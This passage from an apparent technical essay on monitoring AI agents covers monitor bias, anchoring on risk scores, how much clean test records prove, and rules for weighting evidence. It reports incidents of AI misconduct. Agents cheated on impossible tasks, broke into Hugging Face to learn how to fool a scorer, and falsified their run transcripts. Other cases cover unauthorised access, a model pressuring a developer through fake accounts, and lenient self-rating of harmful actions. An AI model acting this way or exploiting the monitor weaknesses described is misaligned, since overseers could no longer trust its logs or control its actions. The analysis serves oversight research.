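A monitor can also start with a favourable prior that nobody wrote down. Coding agents often review their own work before submitting it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models are lenient when judging actions they have just taken. They asked ten models to rate the same action in a new conversation, where it appeared as material from the user, and also in the same response that produced it or in answer to a follow-up question.

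For software repairs, the researchers could compare the ratings with test results. In a new conversation, a working repair had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one. This fell to 92% when the model gave the rating in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same response as the repair. In another setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code that a planted comment had led it to write. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after leaking it.

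The bias raised the ratings of faulty repairs more than those of working ones, so no threshold can restore the original accuracy. An overly generous prior would be less damaging because it would add the same amount to the log-odds of every repair. The ratings would all rise but stay in the same order, and the operator could compensate with a stricter threshold.

Telling a model outright that it had written the code typically made a difference of less than half a point out of ten. The bias depended on the model's action appearing earlier in the conversation as its own output. It was much weaker when another model had written the code, even if the conversation presented that code as the monitor's own. Developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of examples can therefore miss the problem entirely, since the follow-up format still ranked repairs correctly 99% of the time on such examples.

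The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long agent runs is unknown. Letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias. The proposed remedy is to copy the record into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question because the model cannot reuse its processing of the earlier conversation.

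## A payment monitor that copies the risk score it is shown

Cryptocurrency exchanges look for payments that launder money from ransomware, drug markets and other crimes. A statistical model can give each payment a risk score, and in some newer systems AI agents then investigate the payment and write a justification that cites regulations. *Who Makes the Decision?* audits one such system for Bitcoin. The system monitors payments rather than AI agents, but it also has to combine a prior (the risk score) with evidence about the case.

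### From score to flag

A detector first gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1, and a separate model scores the wallets (Bitcoin accounts) linked to it. An investigating agent can see these scores and looks up details of the transaction and its neighbours in the payment network. Another agent then retrieves clauses from six regulatory documents. An AI judge reads the score, the evidence and the clauses, and decides whether to flag the transaction. The deployed judge is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights.

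Next, a checking gate, also an AI model, cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses do not support it. The gate is given no information about how the transaction behaved. Finally, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet that scores at least 0.90, even if the judge cleared it.

### Changing only the score

The researchers tested the judge alone, with the gate and the fixed rule switched off. They showed it 76 bundles of evidence, each once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with a score of 0.90, and changed nothing else. Twenty-four bundles were real Bitcoin transactions, which the dataset describes with anonymous features. Another 28 were written cases of money laundering and matching innocent cases, with the decisive facts in plain language. The remaining 24 tested an invented policy.

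The deployed prompt includes an instruction to match the verdict to a risk tier calculated from the score, so a judge that copied the score was partly just following orders. The researchers therefore also tried a neutral prompt that calls the score an uncertain estimate. The table gives the rise in the share of cases flagged, in percentage points, when the score went from 0.10 to 0.90:

| Judge | Written cases, deployed prompt | Written cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin, deployed prompt | Bitcoin, neutral prompt |
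|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The deployed judge followed the score on nearly every case when given its own prompt. Neutral wording roughly halved the effect for this model and nearly eliminated it for the others on the written cases. A low figure does not prove that a judge used the evidence. Qwen2.5 14B has a zero in the last column because it never flagged a Bitcoin transaction under the neutral prompt.

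In the written cases where the score was wrong (0.10 for a violation or 0.90 for an innocent case), the deployed judge followed it in 96% of calls, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 70B and 42% for Qwen2.5 14B.

Bayes' rule shows when following the score is reasonable. Suppose the score is a calibrated probability, and the judge should flag any transaction that is more likely illicit than not. Scores of 0.10 and 0.90 correspond to odds of 1 to 9 and 9 to 1. If the rest of the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 9 or below 1/9, it outweighs either score, and the verdict should be the same for both. Decisive facts stated in plain language should easily be that strong. If the judge can't interpret the evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the verdict should follow the score.

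The Bitcoin evidence was close to useless to these judges. Without the score, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 89% of illicit transactions and 87% of licit ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. Qwen2.5 14B flagged 33% and 30%. The researchers accept that deferring to a good detector is not irrational when the features are unreadable. Their detector has an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.87, so a randomly chosen illicit transaction scores higher than a randomly chosen licit one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They criticize the deployed judge for deferring almost as completely when it could read the facts.

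The same model can behave very differently with a different prompt and different evidence. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models rate texts from 0 to 5, and some prompts included a randomly chosen low score presented as the result of an earlier review. Including that score lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rating by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Llama 3.1 8B's fell by only 0.01, which could be chance. These models could read the texts and were not told to match the score. An operator therefore needs to run the injection test on the actual prompt and evidence, because a model known for ignoring earlier scores may not ignore them in a new setting.

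All four judges in the payment audit are small or old by current standards. Newer models may read evidence better, but some still anchor on numbers in the prompt. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 and two Claude models closely tracked an error count supplied in the prompt, while two Gemini models kept undercounting. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites studies that found weaker anchoring in larger or reasoning models, and another that found anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models.

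### Which component made the decision

How much the judge's copying matters depends on whether its verdict affects the outcome. To measure this, the researchers ran the system on 120 cases: 80 licit transactions, half with high risk scores and half with low ones, and 40 hard cases linked to wallets labelled illicit. They then worked out how often the system would flag each case with every combination of the judge, gate and fixed rule switched on or off. When switched off, the judge abstains, the gate lets every flag through, and the rule never fires.

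From these results they calculated each component's Shapley value, a measure of credit from game theory. It is the average change in the chance of a flag when the component is switched on, across every order in which the components could be switched on. Suppose the judge and the rule would both flag a transaction, but the gate would cancel the judge's flag. The rule then gets a credit of 5/6, the judge 1/3 and the gate −1/6. The credits sum to 1 because the full system flags the transaction.

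| Cases | Fixed rule | Judge | Gate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 0.554 | 0.119 | −0.087 | 0.587 |
| 80 licit controls | 0.444 | 0.179 | −0.130 | 0.493 |
| 40 hard cases | 0.775 | 0 | 0 | 0.775 |

The fixed rule contributed 0.554 of the 0.587 total, or about 94%. It acts last, so nothing can cancel its flags. The judge flagged only licit controls, and the gate cancelled most of those flags.

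The rule's large share of the credit does not mean that it was accurate. Only eight of the 40 hard cases were illicit transactions (the others involved a suspect wallet), and the rule flagged four of the eight. It flagged about 70 of the 120 cases overall, so nearly all the flags were on licit transactions. In a separate test on later transactions, the system flagged 12 of 26 illicit ones and 18 of 48 licit ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 (95% interval 0.7 to 2.1). At that ratio, a flag would raise a 5% prior to about 6%.

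The judge's written reasons therefore did not explain the system's decision. An analyst could read a justification full of regulatory citations when the system had flagged the transaction because of one wallet's score. *The Silent Judge* describes a different problem, in which judges' explanations omitted a label that had influenced their verdicts. Here, even an accurate explanation of the judge's verdict would mislead the analyst about the decision, because another component made it.

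The citations were also weak evidence of careful reading. The researchers replaced the clauses in each written case with clauses about a different kind of laundering and hid the score. The deployed judge still flagged 90% of the violations, compared with 100% when the clauses were relevant. Of its 123 flags based on the wrong clauses, 50 quoted one of them word for word. Every quotation passed the system's citation check, which confirms only that the quoted text exists.

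Checking only the final decisions can hide a judge's faults. When the researchers raised the score shown to the judge from 0.1 to 0.9, the judge went from flagging nothing to flagging everything, yet the share of cases flagged in the final decision rose by less than four percentage points. The gate and the fixed rule hid the judge's copying of the score. In the system's first runs, the server also silently cut off long prompts. When the researchers reproduced this fault, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases, but the fixed rule kept producing flags.

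The researchers found a similar division of labour in OCR-APT, a published system for detecting computer attacks. A statistical model selects suspicious activity, and an AI model writes the report. When they gave the AI model 8 malicious and 18 harmless samples, it described all 26 as attacks. They used a small Llama model in place of the original, so the published system may do better.

### Hiding the score

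An obvious remedy is to remove the score from the judge's prompt. The researchers built a version that did this and ran the fixed rule separately. If the judge and the rule disagreed, or the gate rejected a flag, the case went to a person. The table shows how often each judge flagged a transaction when it saw the same evidence with and without the score:

| Judge | Score | High-scoring licit | Low-scoring licit | Illicit |
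|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shown | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Shown | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hidden | 72% | 37% | 75% |

Without the score, Llama flagged everything. Its earlier ability to tell cases apart had come entirely from the score, because only a low score had stopped it from raising an alarm.

Qwen only weakly distinguished illicit transactions from licit ones. It flagged 75% of the illicit transactions and an average of about 55% of the licit controls, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.4. It flagged 62% of the licit transactions among the hard cases, and against those the ratio falls to 1.2. There were only eight illicit transactions, so the difference could be chance. The new design sent all eight to a person, but it also sent 73% of the licit controls, up from 57% when Qwen could see the score.

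Qwen also flagged high-scoring licit transactions almost twice as often as low-scoring ones, although it wasn't shown the scores. This suggests that the remaining evidence still contained some information about the scores.

### How the score gets into the evidence

To check, the researchers tried to predict from the evidence whether a transaction belonged to the high-scoring or low-scoring group. They used only features of the investigation's form, such as the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the agent had reached its step limit. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.80, meaning they ranked a random high-scoring case above a random low-scoring one 80% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the group labels, the AUC fell to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

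The researchers' explanation is that seeing the score affected how the investigating agent searched. The AUC alone doesn't prove this, because a high-scoring transaction may have more wallets to look up, so an agent that never saw the score might also have searched longer. The way the system retrieved regulations is more direct evidence, because the score determined the type of query. On the written cases, these score-based queries found 14% of the relevant clauses, compared with 52% for queries based on the facts. The score-based queries also returned the same clauses for a violation and its innocent counterpart.

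A controlled experiment shows that a prior can change what an agent finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about fictional people and events and a small collection of documents to search. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, while the documents and search budget stayed the same.

The user's suggestion made GPT-5.6 Luna 55.5 percentage points less likely to retrieve any document that supported the correct answer, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41 and 42 points. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Part of the effect on the GPT models may come from the simple keyword search, since a query containing the suggested name tends to return documents that mention it. But a judge that saw only the documents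 these agents retrieved could miss the correct answer even if the operator had deleted the suggestion.

Criminal investigators face the same problem. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes a DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. If this influences the examiner's conclusion, the court counts the identification twice, once from the witness and again through the DNA report. In the payment system, a formula that combined the judge's verdict with the risk score would count the score twice if the score had already influenced the verdict.

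### Separating the prior from the evidence

Separating the score from the evidence has to begin before the judge receives the case. The investigating agent should not see the score and should base its queries on the facts of the transaction. The operator can still use the score to choose which cases to investigate. But if only high-scoring cases are investigated, the agent can infer that any case it receives has a high score, so the operator should also include some randomly chosen low-scoring cases.

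The judge should then record its assessment before a formula adds the score. Dror similarly recommends that forensic examiners study the evidence before they learn the context, and that the person who collects fingerprints at a crime scene not also compare them in the laboratory.

Committing to an assessment first can make model judges harder to sway. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small models compare pairs of summaries whose source labels had been swapped, then revealed the correct labels. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed it 76% to 85% of the time. Judges that first had to write notes with quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone, changed it only 5% to 22% of the time. Most of the tests used paraphrases with the same content, so the labels were not a good reason to prefer either summary. The result does not show whether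 these judges would change their verdicts when new information should matter.

Separation cannot help a judge that has no usable evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault gave workers wrong risk scores. When the displayed score was 11 to 15 out of 20, workers sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. They had usable evidence besides the score, because they could hear the call and read the family's records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, which may have helped.

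The Bitcoin data contained useful evidence, but not in a form the judge could use. A simple statistical model using ten measures of each transaction's place in the payment network achieved a likelihood ratio of 3.2 on 81 illicit and 1,352 licit transactions. That would raise a 5% prior to about 14%. The model did much better than the full system with its AI judge, though the researchers call it a proof of concept because they had only 56 illicit examples to train it on.

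An operator who has separated the prior from the evidence should test the whole process. In the payment audit, the researchers collected the evidence once and then changed the score, so they could measure only how much the judge copied the score. To detect leakage too, the operator should change the score before the investigation starts and rerun everything through the judge's verdict. AI agents vary from run to run, so the operator needs repeat runs with the same score for comparison. If changing the score alters the searches, the retrieved clauses or the verdict more than repetition does, the prior is still influencing the evidence.

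## Evaluation results as grounds for trust

An operator who keeps the prior separate from the evidence still has to choose a number for the prior. A new agent has no reputation, so the number usually has to come from evaluations, the tests that a developer or customer runs before giving the agent real work. A record with no failures is the simplest to interpret, but its value depends on how many tests the agent took and how closely they resembled the job.

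### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of episodes, and the tests are a fair sample of its future work. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 clean tests the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. An operator can use the same formula to work out how many tests to run. The operator needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 episodes.

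The prior in Bayes' rule is the probability that the next episode goes wrong. Laplace's rule estimates this at 1/(n + 2) after n clean tests, or about 0.1% after 1,000. Using the 95% upper bound on the failure rate instead, about 0.3%, would triple the prior odds for the sake of caution, which should be built into the threshold for acting. The bound is useful for checking whether there were enough tests. For example, 1,000 clean tests cannot show that an agent is fit for a job that requires a failure rate below 0.01%.

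One failure in 1,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 0.47% and doubles the expected rate to 0.2%. If the developer then fixes the fault and the agent passes the same tests, the clean rerun is weaker evidence than a clean first run. The developer chose the fix because it passed those tests, so the tests are no longer a fair sample of the agent's future work.

### Discounting the record

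A test may be shorter than the real job, give the agent fewer permissions or leave out the people who would try to trick it. A monitor can allow for these differences by counting each test as a fraction of a real episode. If each test counts as one-tenth of an episode, 1,000 clean tests count as 100 clean episodes, and the expected failure rate is 1/102, or about 1%, instead of 0.1%.

The odds at the two rates differ by a factor of about 10. Counting the tests at full value rather than one-tenth therefore changes the odds by as much as one live signal with a likelihood ratio of 10. An operator who spends months improving a detector without asking how realistic the tests were may be neglecting the larger problem.

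The best guide to the right fraction is how earlier agents behaved in real use. If agents with 1,000 clean tests went on to misbehave in about 1% of real episodes, one-tenth was about right. Early experience with the agent itself also helps. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 after the model's release. METR would have been less confident in the case if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. Those weeks were a much better sample of public use than any test, although they could reveal only incidents that somebody noticed.

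A fixed discount has a weakness, because an operator can make up for it by running more tests. At one-tenth value, 10,000 tests are worth as much as 1,000 real episodes. That is reasonable if each test is a rough imitation of the job, but not if the agent might behave in a way that none of the tests can reveal. For that case, a better formula is:

expected failure rate = (1 − q) × rate implied by the record + q × rate if the record is irrelevant

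Here q is the chance, after seeing the record, that it has no bearing on real work. The last column of this table assumes that q is 10% and that the agent would then fail in 5% of real episodes:

| Clean tests | Full value | One-tenth value | 10% chance that the record is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.5% |

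In the last column, the expected failure rate never falls below 0.5%. Reducing it further would take evidence that lowers q, such as a closer match between the tests and the job.

### Models that recognise tests

A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, might behave well only in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

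A disagreement between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to rule out that a model behaves well because it knows it is being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Both organisations found it the most aggressive model tested. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the evaluation.

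Clean test runs are good evidence about real work if training improved the models, but if the models recognised the tests, those runs are no more informative than a sleeper agent's good acts before its trigger. More tests of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict clean results. Only episodes that the models take to be real can provide evidence that distinguishes them.

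Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A model that believed those instructions might attack a system it would have left alone in ordinary work. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. These failures may therefore overstate the risk in normal use, which clean tests may understate.

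### Conduct too rare for the tests

The same incidents show how easily a search can miss rare conduct. Anthropic found the first three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed and that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

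If each incident took up one transcript, the rate was about 1 in 47,000 in the first search and 1 in 120 million in the last. Even at the higher rate, a set of 1,000 tests would have a 2% chance of including an incident.

Neither rate would be a good prior for an agent with internet access. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of such access, so they provide little evidence of how Claude behaves when it has access. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. A monitor needs the number of incidents divided by the number of episodes in which Claude had a similar opportunity, and that rate could be far higher than 1 in 47,000.

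The evidence a clean record provides also depends on how reliably the checker recognises failures. If the checker catches only half of them, 1,000 clean results provide as much evidence as 500 from a checker that catches them all, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

Tests can also leave out a category of cases. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Even if the 27 correct cases had been a fair sample, they would have left an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate. A thousand more customers with unaccented names would have lowered that bound without testing the faulty rule.

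The paper's method writes test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules. In a trial across four industries, these scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented customer types, so even the better set left about half untested. An operator should therefore keep a separate count for each requirement, much like the separate credentials for each skill that Tomašev and colleagues propose for reputations.

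### Agents that have changed since testing

Many agents rely on text files that people, or the agents themselves, can edit. A skill file, for example, tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. An edit to such a file can suddenly change the agent's behaviour while its model and test record stay the same.

In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) developed a way to score such edits. They collected 63 public skill files and wrote new versions that made an agent either more or less inclined to seek sensitive data, such as passwords. They labelled the resulting 68 pairs of files from −1 (much less inclined) to +1 (much more). A text-embedding model turned each file into 4,096 numbers. The researchers subtracted the old file's numbers from the new file's, then fitted a linear formula that predicted the label from the difference.

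On pairs left out of the fitting, the formula got the direction of the change right in 62 of 68 cases (91.2%). The rank correlation between its scores and the labels was 0.82, so it was also fairly good at ordering the edits by severity. All six errors had scores near zero. A set of keyword rules got only 63.2% right, partly because it could not distinguish an instruction to collect passwords from a warning against doing so. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right, but the formula is faster and, unlike GPT-5.4, always gives the same edit the same score.

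These results come from edits written to change the trait clearly in one direction. Most real edits are harmless, and many would not affect the trait at all. The study also scored the text of the files, not what agents did after the edits. When the researchers tried the system on an agent they used for engineering work, its largest score came from an edit that added remote access to other computers. The edit may have been legitimate, but it increased what the agent could reach, so it was a good reason to look again at the old test record.

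*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance* ties its trust certificate to one version of an agent. If every edit cancelled the certificate, an agent that changes daily would never build up a record. If edits were ignored, the prior for its misbehavior rate would be far too low. The formula with q is a compromise between the two. Suppose the agent passed 1,000 tests, and the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that an edit has made it misbehave in half its episodes. The expected misbehavior rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

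Screening the edit can then raise or lower that figure. If the formula is right 91.2% of the time about both harmful and harmless edits, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 10 in either direction:

| Verdict on the edit | Chance that the edit is harmful | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not screened | 1% | 0.6% |
| Less inclined to seek sensitive data | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| More inclined to seek sensitive data | 9.5% | 4.8% |

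The old record regains most of its value after a favourable verdict and becomes nearly irrelevant after an unfavourable one. With real edits, the likelihood ratio would probably be lower, and both results would be closer to 0.6%.

An agent may have dozens of skills, so the operator also needs to combine their risks. If 50 skills each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a violation, the chance that at least one causes a violation is 4.9%. Leshin and colleagues suggest weighting each skill by how often the agent uses it, which gives 0.1% for a typical use. The weighted figure suits a monitor that watches one task at a time, but it can hide a dangerous skill that the agent rarely uses, so the prior should rise when the agent opens that skill.

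### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report applies this kind of reasoning to catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm caused by a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities. In the next three, Anthropic considers the expected harm from known misalignment low, considers severe unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally "very unlikely", and expects little harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

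Anthropic also thinks that if a model were misaligned anyway, its safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from general misalignment. The last two claims are that the company has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

Four arguments support the claim that general misalignment is very unlikely. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training of the current models and the results of their alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. For example, if an observer starts from even odds and each argument has a likelihood ratio of 1/3,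 four independent arguments would reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If all four rested on the same evidence, the chance would still be 25%. Evaluation awareness could weaken at least two of the arguments at once, because models that hide their aims in tests could distort both the current assessment and those of earlier models.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low" in February. It raised the rating to "low" in August because of cybersecurity incidents, so a few relevant failures outweighed a very large number of uneventful transcripts.

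In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR reports that the company made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

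The doubt about the methods limits how far anyone should update on the "low" rating. If an assessment would return "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is higher, the rating has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Someone who was 80% confident that the risk was low should become 84% confident.

METR's reason for agreeing also limits how long the conclusion will hold. An agent that cannot cause a catastrophe will have a clean record whatever its aims, so the record is evidence of what it can do but not of what it would do with greater abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, also relied partly on limited capabilities and warned that the evaluations might not reveal misaligned reasoning. SiliconANGLE reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model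 more capable than Mythos 5. Trust based on a model's limits has to be reassessed for each more capable successor, even one that passes the same tests.

A low risk of catastrophe also doesn't give most runtime monitors the prior they need. A monitor for unauthorised access needs a prior for how often agents attempt it, including attempts that do little damage. Claude models broke into four sets of outside systems without causing a catastrophe, so the rate of unauthorised access can be very different from the rate of catastrophe.

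### Copies of one model

Test runs often come from copies of the same model, although the discussion so far has treated them as separate pieces of evidence. A break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026 showed that many copies can go wrong together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the break-in for METR during six days at OpenAI's offices (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

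On 8 July, OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them, usually those whose tasks had proved impossible, looked for ways to cheat and discovered that other agents were running at the same time. About 1,200 agents came to share an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

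On 11 July, agents from the board began attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 took part, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The Decoder reported OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

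The agents also tampered with the records of their own runs, falsifying small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The exact share is uncertain because the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. Any falsification matters to an operator because a clean test record and a monitor's live evidence both depend on accurate logs.

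The 700 participants were 58% of the 1,200 agents on the board, but that is not the chance that a typical agent would join such an attack, because most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board. However, some of the 1,200 may have finished their runs before the attack began, and the vast majority of those active on the board on the afternoon of 11 July took part.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.1% chance of joining an attack, the expected number of attackers would have been about one. The actual number shows that their behaviour was strongly linked, but not how much of the link came from having the same model, because the agents also faced similar tasks and recruited one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent. For an operator, any of these links means that evidence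 about one agent bears on the others.

A test record is also weaker evidence when its runs are correlated. The formula used to equate ten AI judges with 3.5 independent ones gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 runs are worth about 91 independent ones, and no number of runs is worth more than 100. That correlation alone justifies giving the tests one-tenth of their full weight.

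During deployment, the same links make one copy's misbehaviour a warning about the rest. A 0.1% chance of misbehaviour per copy could, for example, have either of two causes. If copies make unrelated mistakes, catching one leaves the chance for every other copy at 0.1%. If there is instead a 0.2% chance of a shared fault that makes half of all copies misbehave, catching one proves that the fault is present, and the chance for each of the others rises to 50%.

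Both explanations give the same prior for a single agent, so the operator has to decide in advance how plausible each one is. Even if the operator gives the shared fault only a 10% weight, catching one copy should raise the prior for each of the others from 0.1% to about 5%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, this increase justifies closer checks on all of them.

The warning should apply most strongly to agents that share the same model, instructions and situation. In the Hugging Face case, many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, so another copy with an impossible task deserved more suspicion than one making normal progress. Clean runs on solvable tasks would have given little reason to trust either the first agents or the copies that joined them.

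## One agent episode under four weighting rules

Once an operator has chosen a prior for an agent, the monitor needs a rule for combining it with live evidence. Given the same prior and observations, two rules can produce answers that differ by a factor of thousands. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

A coding agent has up to 200 steps for a task. Its first 100 steps look clean, and at step 101 it copies the company's software-signing keys to an outside server. A bad agent would produce a clean-looking step 90% as often as a good one, so each clean step has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Copying the keys has a likelihood ratio of 2,000. Two agents go through this same run, a trusted one with a 0.1% prior chance of being bad and an unproven one with a 5% chance.

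The monitor could use any of four rules:

- The base-rate rule ignores the trust score. It starts every agent at 1% and multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio.
- The clock average calculates a live probability from even odds and averages it with the prior. The weight on the live probability is the share of the 200 steps completed so far.
- The fixed-type rule starts from the agent's own prior and multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio. It assumes that the agent is either good or bad for the whole episode.
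- The hazard rule does the same, but before each step it adds a small chance that a good agent has just turned bad. This hazard rate is 0.00001 per step for the trusted agent and 0.0005 for the unproven one. An agent that turns bad stays bad.

Just before and just after the agent copies the keys, the rules give these chances that it is bad:

| Rule | Trusted, before | Trusted, after | Unproven, before | Unproven, after |
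|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.00003% | 0.05% | 0.00003% | 0.05% |
| Clock average | 0.05% | 3% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Fixed type | 0.000003% | 0.005% | 0.0001% | 0.3% |
| Hazard | 0.009% | 17% | 0.45% | 91% |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should act when the probability of misbehavior exceeds about 1%. Under the base-rate and fixed-type rules, it would not act against either agent, even after the keys had left the system.

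### Clean steps as a reputation

The fixed-type rule gives such low figures because the agent earns trust with every clean step in the episode. A hundred clean steps multiply the odds by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1/38,000, and a single act with a ratio of 2,000 reverses only part of that drop. It takes 72 clean steps to cancel the act. The difference in trust between the two agents is worth 38 clean steps, so by step 38 the unproven agent has slightly lower odds than the trusted one had at the start.

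This arithmetic is correct if the agent was either good or bad for the whole episode, as the rule assumes. An agent that was bad from the first step would very rarely have looked clean 100 times in a row, so an innocent explanation for copying the keys, however unlikely, would be more plausible than that the agent was bad all along. But the assumption rules out an agent that was good until step 99 and then read a malicious web page. That agent's first 98 steps are no evidence about what it is doing now.

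The clock average ends above the 1% threshold, but for poor reasons. Its live probability starts from even odds, and the prior loses weight just because time passes. It also puts the unproven agent above 1% for most of the episode, whether or not the agent does anything wrong.

### The floor under the hazard rule

With a hazard rate, suspicion cannot fall below a certain level. Call the hazard h. When the agent copies the keys, it may have turned bad at that very step, which adds h to the odds. It may have turned one step earlier and then looked clean once, which adds 0.9h, or two steps earlier, which adds 0.81h. For a long run, the total is:

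h × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10h

The odds after a clean step are 0.9 times this, or 9h. The same floor follows from the update itself. As Halme and Koivunen (2026) set out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a review of methods for detecting changes in streams of data, the monitor adds the chance of a change and then applies the new likelihood ratio. For a small hazard, a clean step therefore gives:

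new odds = 0.9 × (old odds + h)

The odds stop falling when the old and new values are equal, which happens at 9h.

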